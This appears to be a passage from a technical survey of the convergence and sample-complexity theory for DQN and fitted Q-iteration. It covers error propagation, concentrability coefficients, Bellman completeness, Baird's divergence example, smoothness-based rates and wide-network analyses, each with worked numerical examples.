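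In the running example, the starting error is at most 10 and the target error is 0.5. If each term may contribute at most half of the target error, then 10 × 0.9ᴷ must be at most 0.25, which holds from K = 36, and η must be at most 0.025. So 36 target updates are enough if every regression comes within 0.025 of its true answer at every state and action, which is a strict tolerance for functions that range from −10 to 10.

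The even split is simple but uses more transitions than necessary. If the error of a regression on n transitions falls as 1/√n, then 52 updates with a tolerance of 0.046 also reach the target, with 57% fewer transitions in total. Less of the starting error remains after more updates, so the tolerance can be looser.

The recursion also shows that early rounds can be less precise than later ones. Each later round multiplies an earlier error by at most 0.9, so an error made 22 rounds before the end shrinks to at most about a tenth of its original size. Weissmann and colleagues take advantage of this with their growing intervals.

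The factor 1/(1 − γ) can't be improved in general. With γ = 0.9, if every regression is 0.025 too high everywhere, the excess builds up to 0.025 + 0.0225 + 0.02025 + …, which approaches 0.25. Errors with random signs would partly cancel, but the bound must also hold when all the errors have the same sign.

### When only the average error is small

Least-squares regression minimizes an average squared error, and the usual theorems bound its root-mean-square error under the distribution of the data. The error can therefore be large where data are sparse, and these regions need not be narrow. If the data are uniform over the eight-dimensional unit cube, a network can be wrong by 10 throughout a smaller cube with sides of 0.22 and have a root-mean-square error below 0.025.

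The recursion above needs the largest error, so it doesn't apply directly. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) points out that error propagation is easy to handle in sup norm, while a weighted norm requires tracking how the distribution of states shifts. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) gives a short argument for this, based on Rémi Munos's 2007 work.

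For any function f of states and actions, let Pₖf be its expected value one step later, if the agent picks its next action greedily according to Qₖ. Let P*f be the same for an agent that acts optimally. Then, at every state and action,

γP*(Qₖ − Q*) + eₖ ≤ Qₖ₊₁ − Q* ≤ γPₖ(Qₖ − Q*) + eₖ.

The upper bound uses TQₖ = r + γPₖQₖ, which holds because the greedy action attains the maximum of Qₖ. TQ* is at least r + γPₖQ*, because a maximum over actions is at least the value of any one action. Subtracting gives TQₖ − TQ* ≤ γPₖ(Qₖ − Q*), and adding eₖ gives the upper bound. The same argument with the optimal action gives the lower bound.

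Repeating the upper bound gives

Q_K − Q* ≤ e_{K−1} + γP_{K−1}e_{K−2} + γ²P_{K−1}P_{K−2}e_{K−3} + … ,

plus a starting term of size at most γᴷ‖Q₀ − Q*‖∞. The lower bound gives a similar sum with P* throughout. The regression error from m rounds before the last therefore contributes through its average over the places the agent could reach m steps later.

Let ρ be the distribution of the data and μ the distribution under which we want the final error to be small. Start the agent from μ, and let w be the ratio between the probability of each state-action pair m steps later and its probability in the data. The average of |e| over the pairs that the agent reaches is the average of w|e| over the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of w times the root mean square of e, both under ρ. Define C(m) as the largest root mean square of w over all sequences of policies.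 If C(m) ≤ C for every m and every regression has a root-mean-square error of at most η, then

average of |Q_K − Q*| under μ ≤ 2γᴷ‖Q₀ − Q*‖∞ + 2Cη/(1 − γ).

The factor of 2 comes from adding the upper and lower bounds. C is a concentrability coefficient. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, bound the performance of a related algorithm using a discounted average of such coefficients. Fan and colleagues use the average

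φ = (1 − γ)² × ( C(1) + 2γC(2) + 3γ²C(3) + … ),

whose weights add up to 1. At γ = 0.9 these weights are centered on m = 19, so the data must cover what the agent can reach well beyond the horizon of 10 steps.

The inequality bounds an average under μ, so bounding the largest error requires further assumptions, such as a limit on how steep the networks can be. Choosing μ to be a single point doesn't give a sup-norm bound, because C(0) is then infinite whenever that point has zero probability under the data distribution.

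### Good and bad coverage

Coverage is good when the environment is noisy. Suppose the data are uniform over the cube and the four actions, and the next state's density is at most four times the uniform density for any current state and action. A policy may always choose the same action, which makes up only a quarter of the data, so the ratio w can reach 4 × 4 = 16. Since w averages 1 under the data, its mean square is at most 16 and C(m) is at most 4. With μ equal to the data distribution, reaching an average error of 0.5 then requires 42 target updates, with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.0031 in each round.

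Suppose instead that one of the four actions resets all eight sensors to zero. This action takes the agent to a single point that has zero probability under the uniform data, so C(1) is infinite. The regression can be badly wrong at that point without affecting its average error, but the value of the reset action depends entirely on that point. Collecting 1% of the data at the reset point, with the four actions equally frequent, would lower the coefficient for a move there to 20.

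Even if every C(m) is finite, their weighted average may be infinite. Suppose each action halves all eight coordinates of the state. After m steps, an agent that started from a uniformly random state is in a cube with 1/256ᵐ of the original volume. C(m) then grows at least as fast as 16ᵐ, and the discount of 0.9ᵐ shrinks too slowly to offset this growth.

These coefficients allow for any pattern of errors, including ones the networks can't produce. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) uses a narrower definition for evaluating a fixed policy. It takes the largest ratio, over functions in the class, of the mean-square Bellman error on the policy's own states to that on the data. If the functions are linear in a few features, their values at some points constrain their values at others, so this ratio can be finite even when the policy visits points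 that aren't in the data.

### What goes wrong without Bellman completeness

A regression can only return a network from its class, and TQₖ may lie outside it. Munos and Szepesvári measure how far outside it can lie with the inherent Bellman residual, also called the inherent Bellman error. This is the largest distance, over all networks Q in the class, from TQ to the nearest network in the class. Bellman completeness means that this error is zero, or close to zero in the approximate version. More data doesn't reduce the error, and each round can add it again. In the running example, a sup-norm inherent Bellman error above 0.05 would by itself keep the recursion's bound above the target of 0.5, since 0.05/(1 − γ) is 0.5.

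Realizability doesn't prevent this. Consider two states with one action each, which leads to the second state from both. All rewards are zero, so Q* is zero. Let the class consist of the functions with value w at the first state and 2w at the second. It contains Q*, at w = 0. But T turns the function with weight w into 1.8w at both states, which no function in the class matches unless w = 0. With data divided equally between the states, the best fit has the weight v that minimizes

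(v − 1.8w)² + (2v − 1.8w)²,

which is v = 1.08w. The weight grows by 8% in every round, and after 36 rounds it is 16 times as large as at the start. This happens with unlimited data, exact regression, excellent coverage and a class that contains the right answer. Clipping the estimates to the range from −10 to 10 would stop the growth, but the estimate at the second state would end up at 10 or −10 and stay there.

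The weight would shrink to zero if less than a third of the data came from the first state. An agent that follows its own trajectory in this problem spends nearly all its time in the second state, so the data it collects would meet this condition.

A better algorithm cannot fully solve the problem. When Fan and colleagues wrote, the need for some form of completeness was a conjecture. According to *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026), Foster and colleagues proved in 2022 that realizability and concentrability alone are not enough for sample-efficient learning from a fixed dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collects ways to weaken one assumption by strengthening another. With completeness, the data need to cover only a single policy, provided that the class contains the value functions of all policies. If the data cover all policies, the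 class needs to contain the value function of only one. Completeness becomes unnecessary under a stronger coverage condition, which limits how much more likely any next state can be than it is in the data. The method for that case is a tournament between candidate functions rather than fitted Q-iteration.

Making the network larger may not help either. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding one function to a class can break its completeness. In the two-state problem, a class that contains only the zero function is complete, because T maps zero to zero. Adding the function with values 1 and 2 breaks completeness, because T maps it to the function with value 1.8 at both states, which is not in the class.

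Fan and colleagues obtain approximate completeness from the smoothness of the environment. In the formula

(Tf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ ∫ max f(s′, a′) p(s′ | s, a) ds′,

where p is the density of the next state, the current state s appears only in r and p. If both vary smoothly with s, then so does Tf, however irregular f may be. A network class that approximates all functions of that smoothness therefore contains a good fit in every round. Fan and colleagues show that deterministic transitions can satisfy their condition too, if the rewards and the transition function are regular enough. This doesn't guarantee coverage, however. The action that halves all coordinates is perfectly smooth, and its concentrability coefficient is infinite.

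### Divergence with linear functions

The best-known example of divergence is Leemon Baird's. He proposed it in 1995 to show that TD learning can diverge (Yao, 2023, *Baird Counterexample is Solved*). It has seven states, and every transition leads to the seventh. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero too. The estimates are linear in eight weights, with 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. Suppose the algorithm updates the seven states equally often with a small step size. If the seventh estimate is large and positive, the updates at the other six states raise w₈, which raises the seventh estimate further. A direct calculation shows that the weights grow without limit for any discount above 15/17, or about 0.88.

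Baird's example diverges for a different reason than the two-state problem. Its eight weights can represent any values for the seven states, so the function class is complete. If the algorithm froze its targets and finished each regression, every round would apply the Bellman operator exactly and the estimates would converge. They diverge because the targets change with every update and the data don't follow the agent's own trajectory.

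Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2*, prove that a different choice of data prevents divergence, without frozen targets, a replay buffer, limits on the weights or Bellman completeness. Their algorithm is plain Q-learning with estimates linear in a weight vector w, in a problem with finitely many states and actions. With step sizes α/(t + t₀), they show that, from some time onward,

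E‖wₜ‖² ≤ B₁‖w₀‖²/(t + t₀)^(B₂α) + B₃,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w and B₁, B₂ and B₃ are constants. So the expected squared length of the weight vector stays bounded, and the influence of the starting weights fades. The theorem does not show that the estimates approach Q*, or even that they settle down. Liu and colleagues point out that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard even when Q* is linear in the features, so a bounded set may be the most one can expect under such weak assumptions.

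The result holds for a particular behavior policy, which mixes uniformly random actions with a softmax rule, like the policy that Nanda and Chen analyze for a table. Here, the softmax rule chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(b × its estimate), where b is a large constant when ‖w‖ is below 1 and that constant divided by ‖w‖ otherwise. The policy is therefore close to greedy but changes only gradually with the weights, however large they become. Under this policy, the average update points back toward zero whenever the weights are large. The proof requires the probability of taking a uniformly random action to be below (1 − γ)²/((1 − γ)² + γ²), which is 1.2% at γ = 0.9. It also assumes that uniformly random behavior can reach every state from every other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period.

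Liu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a version of Baird's problem, and the weights stayed bounded in ten runs of about 1,500 steps. They used a discount of 0.99 and a 10% probability of random actions, though at that discount the proof allows at most about 0.01%. The experiment suggests that this limit is stricter than necessary, but it doesn't test the theorem.

### From an error in Q to a loss of reward

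Suppose an estimate Q is within ε of Q* everywhere, and an agent always takes the action a with the highest estimate. Let a* be the optimal action. Then

Q*(s, a*) ≤ Q(s, a*) + ε ≤ Q(s, a) + ε ≤ Q*(s, a) + 2ε,

so each choice gives up at most 2ε. The agent's total loss is the discounted sum of these shortfalls along its path, which is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

In the running example, an error of 0.5 guarantees only that the policy loses at most 10, half of the full range from −10 to 10. This bound is tight, because the loss can reach 10 in a problem with one state and two actions. Both actions return to the same state, with rewards 0 and −1, so their true values are 0 and −1. Estimates of −0.5 for both actions are within 0.5 of the true values, but if the agent breaks the tie the wrong way, it takes the bad action forever and loses 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.5, the estimates must be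 within 0.025 of the true values. By the sup-norm recursion, this takes 64 target updates with a tolerance of 0.00125 in each round.

The propagation theorem of Fan and colleagues combines this conversion with the weighted argument. If every regression has a root-mean-square error of at most η, and R is the largest possible reward, then

average loss under μ ≤ 2γφη/(1 − γ)² + 4γᴷ⁺¹R/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the errors of the rounds, and the other comes from adding up the agent's shortfalls. In the running example, the bound on the average loss is 180φη + 400 × 0.9ᴷ⁺¹. With φ = 4, the bound falls below 0.5 after K = 70 target updates with a tolerance of η = 0.00035.

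The exact horizon factor depends on the proof. In a bound from *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), the factor is 2γ/(1 − γ)³, which is 1,800 at γ = 0.9 instead of 180. This factor and the square root of a concentrability coefficient both multiply the sum of the statistical error and twice the inherent Bellman error. The bound's starting term shrinks as γ^(K/2), so removing the starting error takes about twice as many target updates.

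### When one action is clearly best

These bounds cover the case where the agent chooses wrongly at every state. But by the inequality above, an estimate within ε of Q* can lead to a wrong choice only if some worse action has a value within 2ε of the best action's. If the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions exceeds 1 at every state, an error below 0.5 leaves the greedy policy optimal, and the bound on the loss falls from 10 to zero.

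In most problems the gap is small at some states. Suppose that, among the states the greedy policy visits, the gap is at most u with probability at most Buᵅ. The agent then loses at most 2ε at each affected state, and at most a fraction B(2ε)ᵅ of the states are affected, so its total loss is at most B(2ε)¹⁺ᵅ/(1 − γ). With B = 0.1, α = 1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.01, while the general bound is 1.

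Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, works out how this exponent changes with the way one measures the error. The paper is about a different algorithm, in which the network estimates the values of states and a predictive model scores the actions. The problems end after a fixed number of steps. The training target depends on the action that the agent actually took, so a wrong choice adds to the error of the round. If the scores are within Λ of those computed from the frozen network, and the gaps in the latter satisfy the condition above under the replay distribution, this added error is at most

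B^(1/r) × (2Λ)^(1 + α/r),

where r = 1 gives the average error and r = 2 the root mean square. With the same B and α and Λ = 0.05, it is at most 0.001 on average and 0.01 in root mean square, while the bound without a gap condition is 0.1.

The choice of r depends on coverage. If the density ratio w is bounded at every state, the average error is enough and the exponent is 1 + α. If only the mean square of w is bounded, as in the coefficients C(m), the proof needs the root mean square error and the exponent falls to 1 + α/2.

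Kolomeytsev gives an example showing that these exponents are sharp for one update. In the example, the gap grows in proportion to a coordinate t, and a small change in the values of the two possible next states reverses the agent's choice wherever the gap is below 2Λ. For α = 1 and r = 1, the resulting error is exactly half the bound. The example doesn't settle whether the exponents and the worst horizon factors can occur together in a full run.

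The condition on the frozen network's gaps is hard to check in advance, but a condition on the optimal gaps can imply it. If the frozen scores are within δ of the optimal ones, a frozen gap of at most u implies an optimal gap of at most u + 2δ. The bound includes a separate term for the total probability of states with exact ties.

In Q-learning, the action is an input to the network and the target takes the maximum over next actions, so a wrong choice during data collection doesn't bias the regression in this way. The gap matters for the policy the agent follows after training. Without any condition on the gaps, errors in the scores can cause a lasting loss. Kolomeytsev constructs a three-step problem with two actions in which a constant error of η in the predicted rewards leaves a loss of nearly 2γη, no matter how many target updates follow.

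## Counting samples when the value function is smooth

Error propagation converts a target for the final error into a limit on the error in each regression. In the noisy environment of the last section, reaching an average error of 0.5 took 42 rounds, each with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.0031. The number of transitions required per round depends on how complex the function to be learned, TQₖ, can be. The analyses in this section limit this complexity by assuming some form of smoothness. They also assume that training finds the best-fitting network, and they bound errors or losses averaged over a distribution, not the largest error.

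The bound on a round comes from choosing a network size that balances approximation error against estimation error. Approximation error arises when the network is too small to fit TQₖ closely, and estimation error arises when it is so large that it also fits the noise in the targets.

### How smoothness limits the size of the network

A function f is Hölder smooth with exponent s, for s between 0 and 1, if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ M‖x − y‖ˢ for some constant M. For larger s, let k be the largest whole number below s. The function must have bounded derivatives up to order k, and those of order k must satisfy the same inequality with exponent s − k. At s = 2, for example, the slope can change only at a limited rate.

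It follows that within a distance h of any point, f differs from some polynomial by at most a constant times hˢ. If we cut the d-dimensional unit cube into cells with sides of length h and fit one polynomial in each, there are h⁻ᵈ cells, so the total number W of coefficients is proportional to h⁻ᵈ. The bound on the approximation error is therefore proportional to W^(−s/d). With s = 2 and d = 8, the bound falls as W^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many coefficients.

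ReLU networks do about as well. Fan and colleagues use Johannes Schmidt-Hieber's construction, which assembles the local polynomials from ReLU units in a sparse network, where most weights are zero. ReLU units can't multiply two numbers exactly, but each additional layer reduces the error of the product by a constant factor, so a depth of order log n makes this error negligible.

### How noise limits it from the other side

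Write g for TQₖ, f̂ for the fitted network, f\* for the network in the class that is closest to g, and y = g + ξ for the noisy targets. Since f̂ fits the targets at least as well as f\* does, expanding the squares gives

average of (f̂ − g)² ≤ average of (f\* − g)² + 2 × average of ξ(f̂ − f\*),

where the averages run over the n transitions. For a fixed network f, the average of ξ(f − f\*) is usually no larger than about V‖f − f\*‖/√n. Here V measures the noise and ‖·‖ is the root mean square over the data. In the running example V is 10, because the targets lie in an interval of width 20.

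But f̂ is not fixed in advance, because the noise influences which network fits best. If the class contained only N networks, a union bound would show that, with high probability, the average for every one of them is at most about V‖f − f\*‖√(2 ln N/n). Let a be the root-mean-square error of f\* and r that of f̂. The distance between f̂ and f\* is at most r + a, so

r² ≤ a² + 2V(r + a)√(2 ln N/n).

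Moving a² to the left and dividing by r + a leaves

r ≤ a + 2V√(2 ln N/n).

A class of networks with real-valued weights is infinite, so the proof replaces it with a finite list. The covering number N(δ) is the smallest number of functions such that every network in the class lies within δ of one of them in sup norm. Rounding each of the W nonzero weights to a fine grid gives such a list. Its length grows exponentially in W, so ln N(δ) is roughly W times some logarithms. The rounding adds an error of order δ to the squared error, which is negligible at δ = 1/n. Extending the bound from the observed states to the whole distribution adds an error of the same order as the noise term. The one-round theorem of Fan and colleagues also has this form, bounding the squared error by 4a² plus a constant times V² ln N/n, where a now covers the worst target that any network in the class can produce.

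### Balancing the two errors

Without constants and logarithms, the bound on the round is

r ≈ W^(−s/d) + √(W/n).

The two terms are equal when W = n^(d/(2s+d)), and each is then n^(−s/(2s+d)). For s = 2 and d = 8, the network should have about n^(2/3) nonzero weights, and the error falls as n^(−1/6). Halving the approximation error then takes 16 times as many weights, and halving the estimation error as well takes 4 × 16 = 64 times as many transitions. In general, halving both errors multiplies the number of transitions by 2^(2+d/s), which depends on dimension and smoothness only through their ratio.

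If the error of one round with n transitions were exactly 10 × n^(−1/6), each of the 42 rounds would need 1.1 × 10²¹ transitions to meet a tolerance of 0.0031.

No other regression method can improve the exponent for this class of functions. Suppose the function has a bump of height hˢ in each cell of side h, pointing up or down at random. About nhᵈ transitions fall into each cell, and a method can determine the bump's direction from them only if hˢ is larger than roughly V/√(nhᵈ). For smaller bumps, the method can only guess, so it makes an error of order hˢ. Setting hˢ equal to V/√(nhᵈ) gives hˢ proportional to n^(−s/(2s+d)), the same rate as before. The amount of data required for a given error therefore grows exponentially with d, which is known as the curse of dimensionality.

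### The first theorem of this kind for DQN

Fan and colleagues combined such a bound with error propagation and obtained the first statistical rate for DQN. They assume that the state lies in the unit cube, that each round uses n new independent transitions, and that TQ is smooth for every network Q in the class. With concentrability coefficient φ and rewards of size at most R, the average loss of the final policy is at most

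C × φγ/(1 − γ)² × (log n)ᵖ × n^(−s/(2s+d)) + 4γᴷ⁺¹R/(1 − γ)²,

where C includes a factor for the number of actions and p is a constant. The second term is what remains of the starting error after K rounds. To halve the whole bound at γ = 0.9, s = 2 and d = 8, one needs 64 times the data per round and about seven more rounds.

The powers of log n come from the covering number, whose logarithm is at most about (nonzero weights) × (depth) × log(width). In the theorem, the depth is a power of log n, the number of nonzero weights includes the same power as a factor, and log(width) contributes one more factor of log n.

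These powers also leave out a constant that grows very fast with dimension. Schmidt-Hieber's construction allows up to 141 × (d + s + 1)^(3+d) nonzero weights per unit of resolution, times a logarithmic factor. For d = 8 and s = 2, the first two factors multiply to 4 × 10¹³. Fan and colleagues assume that (d + s + 1)^(3+d), here 11¹¹, is at most of order (log n)^q for some constant q, and p must then exceed 3 + 4q. At a million transitions, with the constant in that assumption set to 1, q would be 10 and the factor (log n)ᵖ would be about 10⁴⁹. The proof works with only the square root of this factor, but that is still more than 10²⁴, while n^(−1/6) is 0.1. The theorem therefore describes how the error scales once n is enormous, but it gives no usable number for an eight-dimensional problem.

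It also requires the network to grow with the data. The prescribed size depends on d and on s, the smoothness of TQ, which someone training an agent rarely knows.

### Data from a trajectory

Halgryn and colleagues replace the independent draws with dependent ones that satisfy exponential τ-mixing. Roughly, this means that knowing the past changes the average of any Lipschitz function (one with limited steepness) k steps later only a little, and that the change shrinks exponentially in k. The better-known β-mixing condition is stricter, because it requires the whole distribution of the future to become nearly independent of the past.

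Suppose a state x between 0 and 1 moves to x/2 or to x/2 + 1/2, each with probability one half. The binary digits of x then contain every past move, so the current state never becomes independent of past states in the stricter sense. But the starting state's effect on x halves with every step, so the process is exponentially τ-mixing. Nearly deterministic control problems can behave the same way.

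Drawing from a replay buffer preserves the condition if the sampler keeps the transitions in time order and never draws one twice, because two draws k places apart in the sample are then at least k steps apart in time. DQN's usual sampler draws with replacement, so it doesn't meet these requirements.

For a smoothness s and an effective dimension d\*, the average loss of the final policy is at most

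C × φ/(1 − γ)² × (log³ n/n)^(s/(2s+2d\*)) + 4γᴷ⁺¹R/(1 − γ)²,

where C again includes a factor for the number of actions. Here n is the size of the data set for a complete regression. Halgryn and colleagues call this data set a minibatch, but it plays a different role from the 32 transitions in one of DQN's gradient steps.

The exponent has changed from s/(2s + d\*) to s/(2s + 2d\*). With s = 2 and d\* = 8, the rate is n^(−1/10), so halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data instead of 64 times.

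They explain the slower rate by a smaller effective sample size, because nearby transitions carry overlapping information. But under exponential mixing the effective sample size is n/log n, which by itself would cost only a logarithm. The exponent changes because of the way their proof handles the covering number. For dependent data, their inequality bounds the worst noise term over the class by a multiple of ln N, where the argument for independent data has √(ln N). The error of a round becomes

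r ≈ W^(−s/d\*) + W/√n,

again without logarithms. Halving the approximation error still takes 16 times the weights, but the second term is now proportional to W, so n has to grow by 4 × 16² = 1,024. The factor log³ n has the same origin: squaring ln N produces two logarithms, and the effective sample size adds the third.

The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that dependent data really worsen the exponent this much. For trajectories that satisfy the stricter β-mixing condition at an exponential rate, a simple argument avoids the worse exponent. If we keep one transition in every k, where k is a large multiple of log n, we can pair the retained transitions with independent draws so that the two sets are identical, except with a probability of order 1/n. The bound for independent data then applies to the n/k retained transitions, and its exponent is still s/(2s + d\*). It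 is less clear whether the worse exponent is unavoidable under τ-mixing alone.

The theorem also assumes that the data come from a fixed behavior policy, as most single-trajectory theorems for tabular Q-learning do. It further assumes that the noise in the targets is independent of the state and action. This holds if the environment is deterministic, but fails if some actions have deterministic outcomes and others have random ones.

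### When the effective dimension is small

Both theorems allow TQ to be a composition of simpler functions, and then the number of inputs to each simpler function replaces the dimension of the state. In Fan and colleagues' version, TQ is a chain of layers. Each component of layer j depends on at most tⱼ inputs and has smoothness βⱼ. The rate is

the largest, over all layers j, of n^(−βⱼ\*/(2βⱼ\*+tⱼ)),

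where βⱼ\* is βⱼ multiplied by min(β, 1) for every later layer. The correction is there because a rough outer function magnifies errors made further inside: the square root, with smoothness 1/2, can turn an error of 0.01 into one of 0.1. They describe the result as the fastest of the layers' rates, but the maximum selects the slowest, so the hardest layer determines the bound. The statement of the theorem also sets βⱼ\* to 1 for the last layer. The proof uses the last layer's actual smoothness, which is necessary for the rates quoted here.

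Halgryn and colleagues require a smoothness of at least 1 in every layer, so they need no such correction. Their d\* and s belong to the component with the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness.

The table gives the consequences for s = 2. The last two columns are based on a tolerance of 0.0031 and an assumed error per round of 10 times the rate, ignoring logarithms.

| d\* | Data to halve the error, independent | Data to halve the error, mixing | Transitions per round, independent | Transitions per round, mixing |
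| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.7 times | 8 times | 6 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 8 times | 16 times | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | 16 times | 64 times | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ |
| 8 | 64 times | 1,024 times | 10²¹ | 10³⁵ |

The upper rows apply to a task only if TQ has the simple structure for every network Q in the class, which is a demanding condition.

Take an additive model, in which TQ is a sum of eight functions of one sensor each. The sum has eight inputs but is perfectly smooth, so d\* is 1. But TQ is additive for every Q only if the density p(s′ | s, a) of the next state is a sum of terms that depend on one sensor each. That describes an odd environment, in which the reading of one randomly chosen sensor alone determines where the agent goes next. Eight sensors that evolve independently don't meet this condition, because their joint density is a product.

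Redundant sensors are a more plausible case. Suppose four of the eight sensors measure a cart's position and the other four measure its velocity, and both the reward and the distribution of the next readings depend only on the average position reading and the average velocity reading. Then TQ is a function of two numbers, however irregularly Q depends on the individual sensors, and d\* is 2. Fan and colleagues give a more general condition, which requires the density of the next state to have the form h₁(h₂(s, a), h₃(s′)), where h₂ reduces the state to a few features, and TQ to depend smoothly on those features.

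The theorem of Halgryn and colleagues also covers states that fill only a small part of the cube, as measured by their Minkowski dimension. This is the rate at which the number of small balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink. If the eight readings are exact functions of two joint angles, the states lie on a curved surface with a Minkowski dimension of 2, and the network has to be accurate only on that surface. Independent noise in every sensor would spread the states through all eight dimensions and raise the Minkowski dimension to 8. Such noise need not be a problem in the cart example, as long as only the averages of the readings matter.

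Fan and colleagues can't use this second kind of structure, because their coverage condition requires distributions with a density on the whole cube, and a distribution supported on a surface has no such density.

### A rate that does not depend on the dimension

Instead of counting derivatives, one can assume that the functions are easy for a particular learning method. Long, Han and E (2021), in *An $L^2$ Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions*, do this for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer. Their problems consist of episodes with H steps. A simulator supplies n transitions for each step, and the algorithm fits one Q-function per step, working backward from the last. The fit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. With high probability, the loss of the final policy is at most of order

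κH³n^(−1/4),

up to logarithms and a factor for the number of actions, where κ is a concentrability coefficient. Halving the error takes 16 times the data, whatever the dimension of the state.

For networks, the relevant functions are weighted averages of ReLU units, possibly infinitely many, with a finite total weight. These functions form the Barron space, and a function's Barron norm is the smallest total weight needed to write it this way. A random sample of m units approximates the average with an error of about the norm divided by √m. The dimension does not appear in this error, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the size of the sample and not on the size of the country.

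It drops out of the estimation error for a similar reason. Long and colleagues measure the class by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well its functions can match n random plus and minus signs on average. For networks with bounded norm, this complexity is at most a constant times the norm divided by √n, however many units the networks have. The squared error of a round is then of order 1/√n, so the error is of order n^(−1/4). A width of order √n is enough to reach this rate.

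The n^(−1/4) rate equals the Hölder rate when d/s = 2. It is faster than the Hölder rate in the eight-dimensional example with s = 2, and slower for a function of two variables with the same smoothness.

The bound can still depend on dimension through the Barron norm. Long and colleagues assume a bound on this norm for the reward and for the next state's density relative to a reference distribution. Suppose each of the eight sensors moves by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The density of the next state then peaks at about 64,000. Any reference distribution on the cube has a density of at most 1 somewhere, so the ratio of the two can reach about 64,000. A function on this cube can't exceed √8 times its Barron norm, so the norm is at least 22,000. With sixteen sensors it would be at least a billion. The bound on the loss grows with the square root of the norm, and κ may grow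 as well. The rate is most useful when the next state is widely spread out or when few coordinates matter.

The restriction to average errors is also essential. Long and colleagues state that, for the same function classes, achieving a sup-norm error of ε requires at least on the order of ε⁻ᵈ samples.

### Small networks exist, but training has to find them

Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse (2025), in *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes*, bound the size of the network needed to approximate Q\*. They consider a sequence of problems, one for each dimension d, with the same discount factor and the same finite set of actions. For each action, the next state is a function t(s, ξ) of the current state s and random noise ξ. They prove that some ReLU network with at most c × dᶜ × ε⁻ᶜ parameters comes within ε of Q\* in root mean square, under any chosen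 distribution of states. The constant c is the same for all d and ε.

The theorem has three main conditions.

- Networks of polynomial size can approximate the reward and the functions t.
- The reward has limited steepness, and its size grows at most polynomially with d.
- Two nearby states that receive the same noise move apart by at most a factor η per step, with γη < 1.

At γ = 0.9, the last condition allows distances to grow by up to 11% per step. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, Q\* changes by at most L(1 + γη + (γη)² + …) = L/(1 − γη) per unit. With a larger η, the sum diverges and Q\* may vary too sharply for the argument to hold. This can happen in an unstable system, where small differences quickly become large ones.

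The proof starts by estimating Q\* at a single state by simulation. The accuracy of a simulated average doesn't depend on the dimension. The method makes a rough estimate from many simulations that each take little computation, then corrects it with fewer simulations that each take more, which keeps the total computation polynomial. A network can carry out the same arithmetic with the random draws stored in its weights. Since the average error over random draws is small, at least one set of draws gives an accurate network.

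This construction uses the reward and the dynamics directly, so the theorem doesn't bound the number of transitions or involve a training algorithm. The theorem could supply the approximation error in a bound on one regression, but fitted Q-iteration needs a network close to TQₖ in every round, not only one close to Q\*. The obvious way to approximate TQₖ is to average many copies of Qₖ, each evaluated at a different simulated next state. For a tolerance of 0.0031 and values between −10 and 10, that takes roughly ten million copies, so the network could grow ten-million-fold in every round.

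Even if a good network of modest size exists in every round, gradient descent may not find it. For example, a small ReLU network can compute whether an odd number of bits in a hidden subset equal 1, but when the subset is large, the gradient at a typical starting point carries almost no information about which bits belong to it. A polynomial bound on the network's size also leaves the exponent unspecified. With c = 10, an eight-dimensional state would contribute a factor of 8¹⁰, about a billion, to the number of parameters.

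### When the agent explores for itself

The theorems so far take the data distribution as given. *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ϵ-Greedy Exploration* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2022) studies an agent that collects its own data over T episodes. After each episode, the agent refits a network to a sample from its replay buffer, then acts ε-greedily. The paper bounds the regret, which is the total reward lost over all episodes compared with an optimal agent. If regret grows sublinearly in T, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

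A deep network provably achieves sublinear regret if its width is of order T^(d/(2s+d)), up to logarithms, and its depth is of order log T. The exponent is the one obtained by balancing approximation error against estimation error. This result assumes that the functions belong to a Besov space, which is larger than the Hölder class because it allows smoothness to vary from place to place, with spikes and even jumps. For functions in the Barron space, one hidden layer with a width of order √T is enough. With T = 1 million episodes, s = 2 and d = 8, the two widths are about 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. An earlier analysis in the lazy regime, where the weights of a very wide network barely move, required a width of order T¹³, or 10⁷⁸ for the same T.

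The analysis treats the sampled transitions as independent, though they may come from different distributions as the policy changes.

Sublinear regret is a limited guarantee, because ε-greedy exploration can still take exponentially long. In a corridor of 20 steps, for example, there might be a reward only at the end, with one of the four actions leading forward and the others leading back to the start. Random actions would then reach the reward about once in 4²⁰, or a trillion, attempts. A theorem on ε-greedy exploration has to exclude such problems or allow for them in its constants. Q can also have large errors in states that the agent rarely visits, even when regret is low, because errors there hardly affect the total reward.

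## Counting gradient steps for very wide networks

For very wide networks, several theorems prove, rather than assume, that gradient steps reach a good fit, and they bound the number of steps needed. They rely on the lazy regime, in which each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model in its weights. The theorems bound errors averaged over the data, mostly mean-square errors.

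### Why a very wide network is nearly linear

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, use a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

Q(W; x) = (1/√m) × the sum over i of bᵢ × max(0, wᵢ·x).

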